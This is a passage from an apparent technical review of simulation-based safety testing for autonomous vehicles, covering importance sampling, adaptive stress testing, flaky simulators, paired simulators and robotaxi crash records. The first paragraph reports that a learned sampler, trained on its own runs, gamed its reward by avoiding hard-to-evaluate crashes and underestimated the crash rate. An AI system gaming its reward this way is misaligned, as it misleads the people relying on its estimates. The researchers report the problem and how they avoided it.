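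Training can cause the network to miss some crashes. The network's reward is zero for a run without a crash and negative for a run with one, and it is most negative when the crash has a large weight. If the network learns from runs it generates itself, it can improve its reward by no longer producing the crashes that are hardest to evaluate. When Feng and colleagues trained a version this way, it underestimated the crash rate. They avoided the problem by collecting the training runs with a fixed sampler that chose the hostile manoeuvre 1 per cent of the time.

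The table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent.

| Test | Plain sampling | Trained sampler | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
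| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

For the 400 m motorway, Feng and colleagues checked the estimate against 234 million plain runs, and the two agreed. At the measured crash rate, those runs contained only about 37 crashes. A type of crash that made up 5 per cent of them would have appeared about twice, so the check could easily have missed an error in the estimated rate of a rare type.

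On the test tracks, a real car running Autoware, an open-source ADS, drove among simulated vehicles. Feng and colleagues used a simpler traffic model for these tests because the model fitted to driving data would have required around 10,000 laps. The figures of 156 and 117 tests therefore apply to the simpler model.

They also trained a network to control eight vehicles at once. It found a crash in which one vehicle cut in ahead of the ego vehicle while two others closed in from behind. That network searched for crashes but did not estimate their probability. The sampler that estimated probabilities changed the behaviour of one vehicle at a time, although Feng and colleagues say that extending it to several is straightforward.

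### Estimates since 2024

A later version of this method produced the crash rate in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, which shares several authors with the *Nature* paper. Autoware.Universe, a newer version of Autoware, drove about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test site in 936 hours. Its estimated crash rate was 3,010 per million miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.0. The laps also revealed a bug in which the ADS replanned its path in a small roundabout and then got stuck. The bug occurred only when another vehicle was in a particular position relative to the ego vehicle. Autoware's developers have since fixed it.

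With a crash rate that high, plain simulation would have estimated it to within 30 per cent after about 10,000 miles. For an ADS as safe as a human driver, it would take about 10 million miles, so importance sampling is much more useful for testing safe systems than unsafe ones. The tested ADS received the exact positions of all other vehicles instead of sensor data, so the estimate excludes perception errors such as Apollo's mistaking two cars for one.

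According to Part I of the same study, the sampler picks which vehicle to change by scoring each one on how likely its next action is in real traffic and how likely that action is to make it collide with the ego vehicle. In the motorway crash, the ego vehicle hits the merging car, so the lead car would score zero and brake only as often as in ordinary traffic. If the sampler raised the chance of a tight cut-in to 50 per cent but left early braking at 1 per cent, an estimate to within 10 per cent would take about 20,000 runs instead of 300. That is still 50 times fewer than plain sampling, but the advantage shrinks with each additional road user who contributes to the crash without colliding with the ego vehicle.

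In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) try to extend importance sampling to longer drives. They argue that earlier samplers do not scale to long sequences of decisions. Their sampler adjusts its distribution to the current situation, and on four test systems it estimated failure probability more accurately than plain sampling and earlier importance samplers.

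Subset simulation splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 1 run in 10 comes within 20 m of a collision, 1 in 10 of those comes within 10 m, 1 in 10 of those within 3 m, and 1 in 10 of those ends in a crash, then the crash probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Each step needs only enough runs to measure a probability of 1 in 10. But like a guided fuzzer, the method depends on the distance score leading to the failure, so it could also miss the crash with the van. Practitioners told Song and colleagues that they already use similar techniques, and that scenarios with many variables are a key limitation.

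### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures but uses a traffic model to decide which ones matter. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, observe that a failure is almost always possible, since an oncoming car can swerve into the ego vehicle's lane at the last moment. They therefore look for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure:

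$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_T} \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure}$$

Here x_t is the random outcome at step t, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or a sensor error. A reinforcement-learning program chooses these outcomes. Its reward is each outcome's log probability, plus a bonus for a failure or a penalty that grows with how far the run was from one. Lee and colleagues used the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

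The total risk of a type of crash depends on all the ways it can happen, not only the most likely one. Suppose one type can happen in only one way, with a probability of 1 in a million, and another can happen in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million. Adaptive stress testing would report the first, although the second is 500 times as common. Once the program has found a failure, the reward also favours more likely versions of it over new types, which may partly explain why the method found fewer types than AV-FUZZER did. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the method tends to repeat the same types and to find crashes that no driver could avoid. After they changed the reward to include knowledge about driving, it found a wider range of failures.

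Koren, Alsaif and colleagues tried the method on a simple driver model approaching a pedestrian crossing in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). In two of their three scenes, the pedestrian was to blame for the crash. In the other, the pedestrian walked almost straight ahead, and the car hit them because its software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. In the two harder scenes, deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1 per cent as many simulation steps as a tree search, and in the easiest it needed 43 per cent as many.

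In one of the harder scenes, only one of the two pedestrians was hit. In the deep-learning solution, the other soon began walking steadily, because any unusual movement would have lowered the reward. When one road user can cause a crash alone, the reward in adaptive stress testing does little to steer the search towards crashes that need two.

### Predicting critical moments

A sampler that intervenes only at critical moments needs a predictor to identify them. If the predictor flags too many harmless moments, the sampler changes behaviour unnecessarily and makes the weights more variable. If it misses a dangerous moment, the failure that follows occurs only as often as in ordinary traffic, so a short campaign will usually not observe it.

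False alarms are hard to avoid when failures are rare. Bai and colleagues tested their predictor on two standard simulations, a lunar lander and a two-legged walking robot. The lander data had 12,600 safe moments for each critical one. The first stage of the predictor detected 99.3 per cent of the critical moments and dismissed 95.0 per cent of the safe ones, or about 630 false alarms per correct alarm. The complete predictor detected 99.2 per cent and dismissed 99.1 per cent, or about 120 false alarms per correct one. For the walker, it missed 7 per cent of the critical moments and still raised about 1,400 false alarms per correct one.

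These ratios assume that the test data had the same share of critical moments as the training data. Bai and colleagues describe the precision as high, but by this calculation fewer than 1 per cent of the alarms are correct. The predictor could still save a lot of simulation, because it raises no alarm for 99 per cent of the lander's safe moments. They did not test driving, which could be harder because the danger may depend on several road users at once.

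### When the traffic model gets combinations wrong

Importance sampling corrects for how the sampler chooses scenarios, but not for errors in the traffic model. O'Kelly and colleagues' sampler chose each vehicle's starting position independently, which may have required extra runs but did not bias the result, because the weights correct for it. If the traffic model wrongly treats road users as independent, every weight is wrong, and the estimate converges to the wrong failure rate as runs are added.

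Suppose each of two drivers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of braking hard at a given moment. If they brake independently, both brake hard together once in a million moments. If half of all hard braking is a response to something both drivers can see, such as debris on the road, they brake together about once in 2,000 moments, 500 times as often. Assuming independence can also overestimate how often two actions coincide, for example when two drivers who want the same gap notice each other.

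The models in this section differ in how they treat dependence between road users. Koren and colleagues treat the pedestrians as fully independent. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment*, each driver responds to the current traffic, so a driver can brake because the car ahead has braked. But the model treats drivers' responses to the same traffic as independent, multiplying their probabilities, and it assigns lapses of attention to each driver separately. It therefore leaves out causes outside the simulation that affect several drivers at once, such as low sun or an accident on the opposite carriageway. O'Kelly and colleagues use one set of driver weights for all the other vehicles in a run, so their drivers are all equally aggressive.

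A model that matches crash statistics may still be inaccurate. When the simulated vehicles in *Behavioral Safety Assessment* all drove like humans, they crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00. But Part I describes adjusting the rates of human error until the simulated crashes matched real ones, so some agreement was expected. A model can also produce the right number of crashes among human drivers but the wrong combinations of behaviour around an ADS. O'Kelly and colleagues note that recordings of ordinary traffic contain no information about how people behave around automated vehicles.

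A tester can measure how much an assumption affects the estimate without running new simulations. Suppose that in the motorway example the lead car brakes early in 10 per cent of trips with a tight cut-in, instead of 1 per cent, because drivers often cut in where traffic is bunching up. The weight of each crash rises from 0.0004 to 0.004, and the same 75 crashes give an estimate of 1 in 1,000. To find out which percentage is right, the tester needs recorded trips that show how often the two events happen together. If they coincide in 1 trip in 10,000, measuring that rate to within 10 per cent takes about a million recorded trips, as many as the simulated runs that importance sampling was meant to avoid.

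## Evidence from other simulators and from public roads

A fuzzer's results show how an ADS behaved in one simulator, often in a single run of each scenario. Researchers have tested how far these results hold by repeating the runs and moving the scenarios to other simulators. Crash reports from driverless taxis add different evidence, because no search algorithm chose the situations they describe.

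### When the same test gives different results

A test is flaky if it passes in some runs and fails in others although nothing in it has changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common flaky tests are. They generated random scenarios for five combinations of simulator and driving system and ran each scenario ten times. Four combinations had 1,000 scenarios each, and the slowest, which used the neural network TransFuser, had 100. They fixed the random seeds and every other source of randomness they could control, so each scenario should have played out the same way every time.

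The table gives the share of scenarios that both passed and failed within the ten runs. "Too close" means less than half a metre.

| Simulator and driving system | Leaving the lane | Too close to a vehicle | Too close to a fixed object | Not reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot (separate modules) | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, TransFuser (end-to-end) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
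| BeamNG, built-in driver, town with traffic | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty one-lane road | 1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The last two rows use the same simulator and driver but different maps and traffic, so traffic may not explain the whole gap. Still, the crowded scenes in which rare combinations occur seem to be the hardest to repeat.

Other measurements of flakiness vary just as widely. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that 31.3 per cent of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA, but none were in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports flakiness of 1 to 5 per cent. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test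 Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run in parallel among the causes of flakiness.

The Pylot results show what this means for a list of failures. Of 1,000 scenarios, 66 brought the ego vehicle too close to another vehicle at least once in ten runs, but a single run of each scenario exposed only 19. If these are the same scenarios as in the table, as the counts suggest, 64 of the 66 also passed at least once. Hardly any of these failures happened every time. (For CARLA's built-in driver, the paper reports 645 such failures with ten runs and none with one, which is hard to reconcile with a flaky rate of 7 per cent.)

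Amini and colleagues conclude that repeating tests finds significantly more failures, but running each scenario ten times also takes ten times as much simulation. At the single-run rate, running 10,000 different scenarios once each would have exposed about 190 failures, compared with the 66 found with repetition. Repetition is therefore a poor way to find failures, though it is a good way to learn how consistently each one recurs.

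A flaky failure can still be real. Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one that was physically impossible, in which the streets disappeared. In 7 of the 20 tests with Pylot, the ego vehicle hit other vehicles in some runs and avoided them in others. An ADS that hits a cyclist in three of ten nearly identical runs has a weakness that matters, because the timing of real traffic also varies by fractions of a second. In 8 of the 20 tests with CARLA's built-in driver, the ego vehicle suddenly began to turn in circles, which is harder to judge because it could reflect a badly tuned controller more than anything that would happen on a road.

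### How an unstable near miss misleads the search

In the motorway scene, the near miss leaves a gap of 1.4 m when the ego vehicle brakes 0.5 seconds after the merging car. If a camera image arrives late and the ego vehicle brakes after 0.6 seconds instead, the gap shrinks to about 2 cm, and any further delay causes a crash. The collision is just as sensitive to this delay, since the ego vehicle stops 26 cm short if it brakes after 0.4 seconds.

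Local search makes this worse because it selects the best score from many runs. Suppose that 20 variants of a seed all leave an average gap of 3 m, and that timing differences spread the results around that average with a standard deviation of 1.4 m. If the spread follows a normal distribution, the smallest of the 20 measured gaps will be about

$$3 - 1.87 \times 1.4 \approx 0.4 \text{ m}$$

The search appears to have reduced the gap from 3 m to 0.4 m, although no variant is more dangerous than the seed. The fuzzer then builds new variants from the one that scored 0.4 m, and their gaps average 3 m again. Since few of them have a gap below 0.4 m, the search may also seem to have stalled, which can trigger a needless restart. The fuzzer is as likely to make the opposite error and drop a dangerous scenario, because one that crashes in three runs out of ten will pass its only run 70 per cent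 of the time.

Repeating only the seeds would limit the effect of variation between runs and add only a modest amount of simulation time. AV-FUZZER created eight seeds in ten hours on one road. Running each seed four more times would have taken 32 simulations, or just under two hours, and averaging the five results would cut the spread from 1.4 m to about 0.6 m. Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky. Using them to decide which tests to repeat reduced the number of simulations with Pylot from 10,000 to 3,631, though the search found somewhat less extreme results than when every test was run ten times.

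### Moving failures to a second simulator

Even a failure that happens on every run may depend on one simulator's physics or images. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three lane-keeping systems in three simulators. When the search used one simulator, an average of 47 per cent of the failures it found also occurred in the others. Their method, MultiSim, runs every scenario in two simulators during the search and favours scenarios where the two results agree. This raised the share to 70 per cent.

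Two simulators can agree with each other and still both differ from a real car. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing agreement with a real car. It used two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, as "digital siblings" to predict what would happen in a digital twin, a simulator built to reproduce one particular vehicle, in this case a 1:16-scale electric car. An earlier study had found that the steering of three neural networks in this twin was statistically indistinguishable from their steering in the physical car.

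The experiment had four steps.

1. A search generated difficult roads in each sibling, 10,260 in all.
2. Each sibling also ran the roads that the search had found in the other.
3. The researchers grouped the roads by number of bends and sharpness of the bends, and calculated the share of failures in each group.
4. They multiplied the two siblings' shares to predict failures in the twin.

If a network always fails on a group of roads in one sibling simulator and never in the other, the product of the two failure rates is zero, so the method predicts no failure. This prediction was correct for roads with three bends and a particular sharpness, where one network failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG or the twin.

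Biagiola and colleagues tested three neural networks, each trained once on simulated images and once on images altered to look real, which gave six cases. In four of them, the two siblings, BeamNG and Udacity, predicted the twin's failures better together than either did alone. Their score is 1 for perfect prediction and would be roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for guesswork, because failures were rare. For one network, the pair scored 0.68, BeamNG 0.65 and Udacity 0.51. The pair's gain over the better sibling was small in all four cases, so a second simulator mainly protects against having picked the worse one.

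Biagiola and colleagues also predicted the twin's failures from how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane in the siblings, whether or not it left the road. This worked much better than counting failures in two of the six cases (0.94 compared with 0.74, and 0.63 compared with 0.40) and made little difference in the other four. Near misses in one simulator can therefore help predict failures in another, at least for lane keeping.

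No other road users took part in this experiment or in the MultiSim tests. In traffic, requiring simulators to agree could also hide real failures. Apollo once mistook two cars side by side for one. If only one of two simulators modelled the laser scanner well enough to reproduce that error, the product would be zero.

### SimFusion: a fast simulator and a detailed one

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) paired two simulators to test ADSs in traffic. The simple one gives the ADS the exact position of every object, while the detailed one simulates vehicle physics and, in CARLA, the laser scanner. Tests ran 1.8 to 4 times faster in the simple simulator. They tested Autoware Mini, a small version of Autoware, with a crossing pedestrian and with a vehicle cutting in, and FrenetiX on a motorway with two to four other vehicles.

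The researchers first ran 592 scenarios in both simulators of a pair. The verdicts agreed in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 per cent for FrenetiX, but almost all of the matching verdicts were passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7 per cent of scenarios. When at least one simulator reported a failure, both did only about 4 to 7 per cent of the time. The paper states that the simple simulators missed more failures than they falsely reported, although its precision and recall figures imply the opposite.

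SimFusion trains a classifier on these paired runs to predict whether the two simulators will agree on a new scenario. SimFusion runs the scenario in the simple simulator if the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence, and in the detailed one otherwise. The table gives the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed.

| Scenario | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
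|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian, 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Cut-in, 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change, 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 44 |

The cut-in row shows that failures found in a simple simulator can be unreliable. Each search ran at least 600 tests in the simple simulator, and none of the failures it reported were confirmed in CARLA.

Speed does not explain SimFusion's lead there, because it ran slightly fewer cut-in tests than the CARLA-only search (305 compared with 320). The classifier does not explain most of the lead either. SimFusion's advantage over a version that chose the simulator at random was 17 per cent for Autoware Mini and 22 per cent for FrenetiX. If those percentages apply to the averages in the table, choosing at random still found about twice as many failures as using the detailed simulator alone. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues suggest that a scenario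 that scores badly in one simulator may score well in the other, and so stay in the search long enough to lead to a failure, but they did not test this explanation.

SimFusion also misses failures. The researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, this time in the detailed one, and 20 per cent of the crossing-pedestrian scenarios and 16 per cent of the motorway scenarios failed. A pass in a simple simulator is therefore weak evidence of safety, even when a classifier has predicted the same result in the detailed one.

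### A crash in which the ego vehicle touched nobody

A second simulator does not help if it runs the same traffic script as the first. A scripted car with no instruction to change lanes will drive into a stopped ego vehicle, while a human driver would probably steer around it. The test therefore cannot show what that manoeuvre might have caused.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2025 involved this kind of manoeuvre. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes it, using the report that Waymo, the driverless taxi company, sent to the US federal regulator. In rainy weather, a routing error sent a Waymo onto the US 101 freeway, although that vehicle was not yet qualified for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 m after an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Over the next 2 minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles joined the freeway and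 drove around it. Then an SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup swerved, broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 m) onto a road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain.

Most of the scores that driving fuzzers use would have shown nothing unusual. AV-FUZZER's safety potential could not have fallen below zero, because a stationary vehicle needs no distance to stop. A stationary vehicle's time to collision with anything ahead is also infinite. The time to collision of a vehicle approaching from behind did fall, but it also fell for the four vehicles that passed safely. The smallest distance to the ego vehicle has the same problem, because every vehicle that steers around an obstacle comes close to it.

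The danger depended on the gap between the SUV and the pickup. If one of the first four drivers had missed a vehicle in the next lane by 10 cm, a score based on the ego vehicle would have been ordinary and would not have led the fuzzer to use that moment as a seed. An oracle that checks for contact with the ego vehicle would have passed even the run with the crash. Liang and colleagues' oracle, which flags a vehicle that stands still for more than 15 seconds on a clear road, would have reported the stop but not the harm that followed.

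A longer simulation is also more likely to include a crash. Vehicles joined the freeway about once every 28 seconds, so a run that ended half a minute after the stop would have included about one of them. If 1 in 20 such drivers meets another vehicle at the wrong moment, the chance of a crash is 5 per cent with one arrival and 23 per cent with five.

A fuzzer could look for such cases by scoring the smallest gap between any two road users, but it would also find many crashes that have nothing to do with the ego vehicle. A tester could separate the two kinds by running the same traffic again without the ego vehicle and checking whether the crash still happens. That comparison works only if the simulated drivers react to other vehicles, because with a fixed script the SUV would change lanes in both runs.

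### A chain that another driver began

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. According to Understanding AI, the Cruise car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. The car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) as it pulled over to the side of the road.

The first collision required another driver's mistake and a pedestrian who landed in a particular place. A fuzzer that scripts each road user separately could produce the driver's mistake, but a pedestrian who can only walk or run could not land in front of another car. An oracle that discards crashes started by another road user might have discarded the whole event. A simulation that ended at the first contact with the ego vehicle would have missed the ADS's clearest mistake, which was pulling over afterwards.

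A rule to stay put after a collision would have prevented the dragging but would cause harm in other cases. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. The right response depends on who is under the vehicle and where, so testing a fix for the dragging would require varying what happens after a crash as well as before it.

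### What robotaxi crash records contain

Understanding AI reviewed the 78 crashes between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and either injured someone or set off an airbag.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
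| Nobody hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Responsibility mixed or unclear | 4 |

The article concludes that other drivers' mistakes caused most of these crashes, and that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always being too cautious, such as by stopping in the wrong place. The crash descriptions come from Waymo, which has an interest in how they portray its cars, but there is little room to dispute who was at fault in 24 of the 48 rear-end crashes, because the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or a red light.

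Going by the article's descriptions, at least 11 of the 78 crashes involved a third road user. In six of those 11, a vehicle ran into a Waymo that was giving way to someone else. Combinations of road-user behaviour therefore also occur in crashes on public roads, though most of the serious crashes in this record were simpler.

Rear-end crashes are also the crashes a fuzzer is most likely to ignore. AV-FUZZER's score covers what lies ahead of and beside the ego vehicle, and many oracles assign fault to the following driver. In at least two of the crashes, however, the Waymo may have braked unnecessarily, and an oracle that always faults the following driver would not flag this. In one of them, the Waymo stopped because it had detected a possible emergency vehicle, which may not have existed.

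### Why a low crash rate can hide rare failures

Waymo estimates that its vehicles had lower crash rates than human drivers in the same cities up to the end of 2025, Understanding AI reports. The estimated rate was 82 per cent lower for crashes that caused an injury, 83 per cent lower for crashes that opened an airbag and 92 per cent lower for crashes that injured a pedestrian. These are the company's own figures, but the article's review of individual crashes is consistent with them.

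This kind of average is little help in detecting any one rare failure. Waymo's fleet probably drove more than 100 million miles during the seven months of the review. A failure that happens once in 50 million miles would have caused about two of the 78 crashes. A count of 78 varies by about nine through chance, so nobody could detect those two in the total, and the average would barely change if Waymo eliminated them. Such a failure also has a 14 per cent chance of not occurring at all in 100 million miles.

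By the rule of three, a type of crash that never occurred in 100 million miles could still happen up to three times in the next 100 million, or about five times a year at the same pace of driving. That limit holds only if the software and the places where it drives stay the same, and both change. On US 101, for example, Waymo had only begun to test its freeway driving, so most of its earlier miles were no evidence about freeways.

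The low rate is nevertheless good evidence that failures in common traffic situations are rare where Waymo operates. It also helps in interpreting fuzzing results, since a vehicle could commit dozens of violations in a simulator and still crash less often than human drivers do on the road.

### Why outsiders cannot tell what a company had simulated

Crash reports describe what happened on the road, but companies keep their scenarios, oracles and simulators private. Biagiola and colleagues note that firms with detailed digital twins are reluctant to disclose them because they give a competitive advantage. Some companies also reveal little about the crashes themselves. Tesla, according to Understanding AI, redacts almost all the important details from its reports.

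The US 101 crash is therefore compatible with all four ways to miss a failure. Waymo's test scenarios may not have put that vehicle on a freeway, because only a routing error could take it there. A search may have been able to generate the scene but had no score to guide it there. An oracle may have ignored a crash between two other vehicles, or the simulated SUV may not have reacted as a driver would. Waymo may also have found the problem and not yet fixed it.

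Counting such crashes also would not show what share of failures a company's simulation testing misses, because crash records leave out the failures that developers found in simulation and fixed.

### What practitioners say about fuzzing

Song and colleagues consulted 21 practitioners at one carmaker in 2026, which provides some evidence about company practice. The practitioners discussed summaries of 17 research papers but did not try the tools, so their comments show what looked useful and feasible at one company.

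They found the fuzzer AutoFuzz promising but could not readily use it. Their infrastructure does not yet support large numbers of arbitrary simulations, and many of their scenarios are recordings of real drives that they cannot freely search or alter. Fuzzing is strongest at altering a near miss until it becomes a crash, and recordings limit this. If a recording contains the near miss from the motorway scene, engineers can replay it against new software, but they cannot make the lead car brake half a second earlier to get the crash. Replay also creates false crashes. If the new software brakes sooner than the vehicle did in the original drive, a recorded car behind it will keep to its old path and drive into it.

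The company is moving from such static tests towards traffic that reacts. The practitioners therefore gave a high relevance rating to a method that trains several surrounding vehicles to create a risky situation together and then has them brake or change lanes. They also valued a method that uses braking distances and acceleration limits to calculate the hardest situation an ADS should still be able to handle, because differences between systems are clearest near that limit. They were more doubtful about MORLOT, whose scenarios they found hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic. They gave the question of how to establish that a simulation is credible 4.2 out of 5, the third-highest rating among the open questions.

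They gave low priority to a tool that searches for deadlocks, in which automated vehicles block each other, because they considered collisions more critical. The Waymo record gives some reason to reconsider that ranking. A deadlock leaves vehicles standing where other drivers do not expect them, and on US 101 one stationary vehicle led to a collision between two others.
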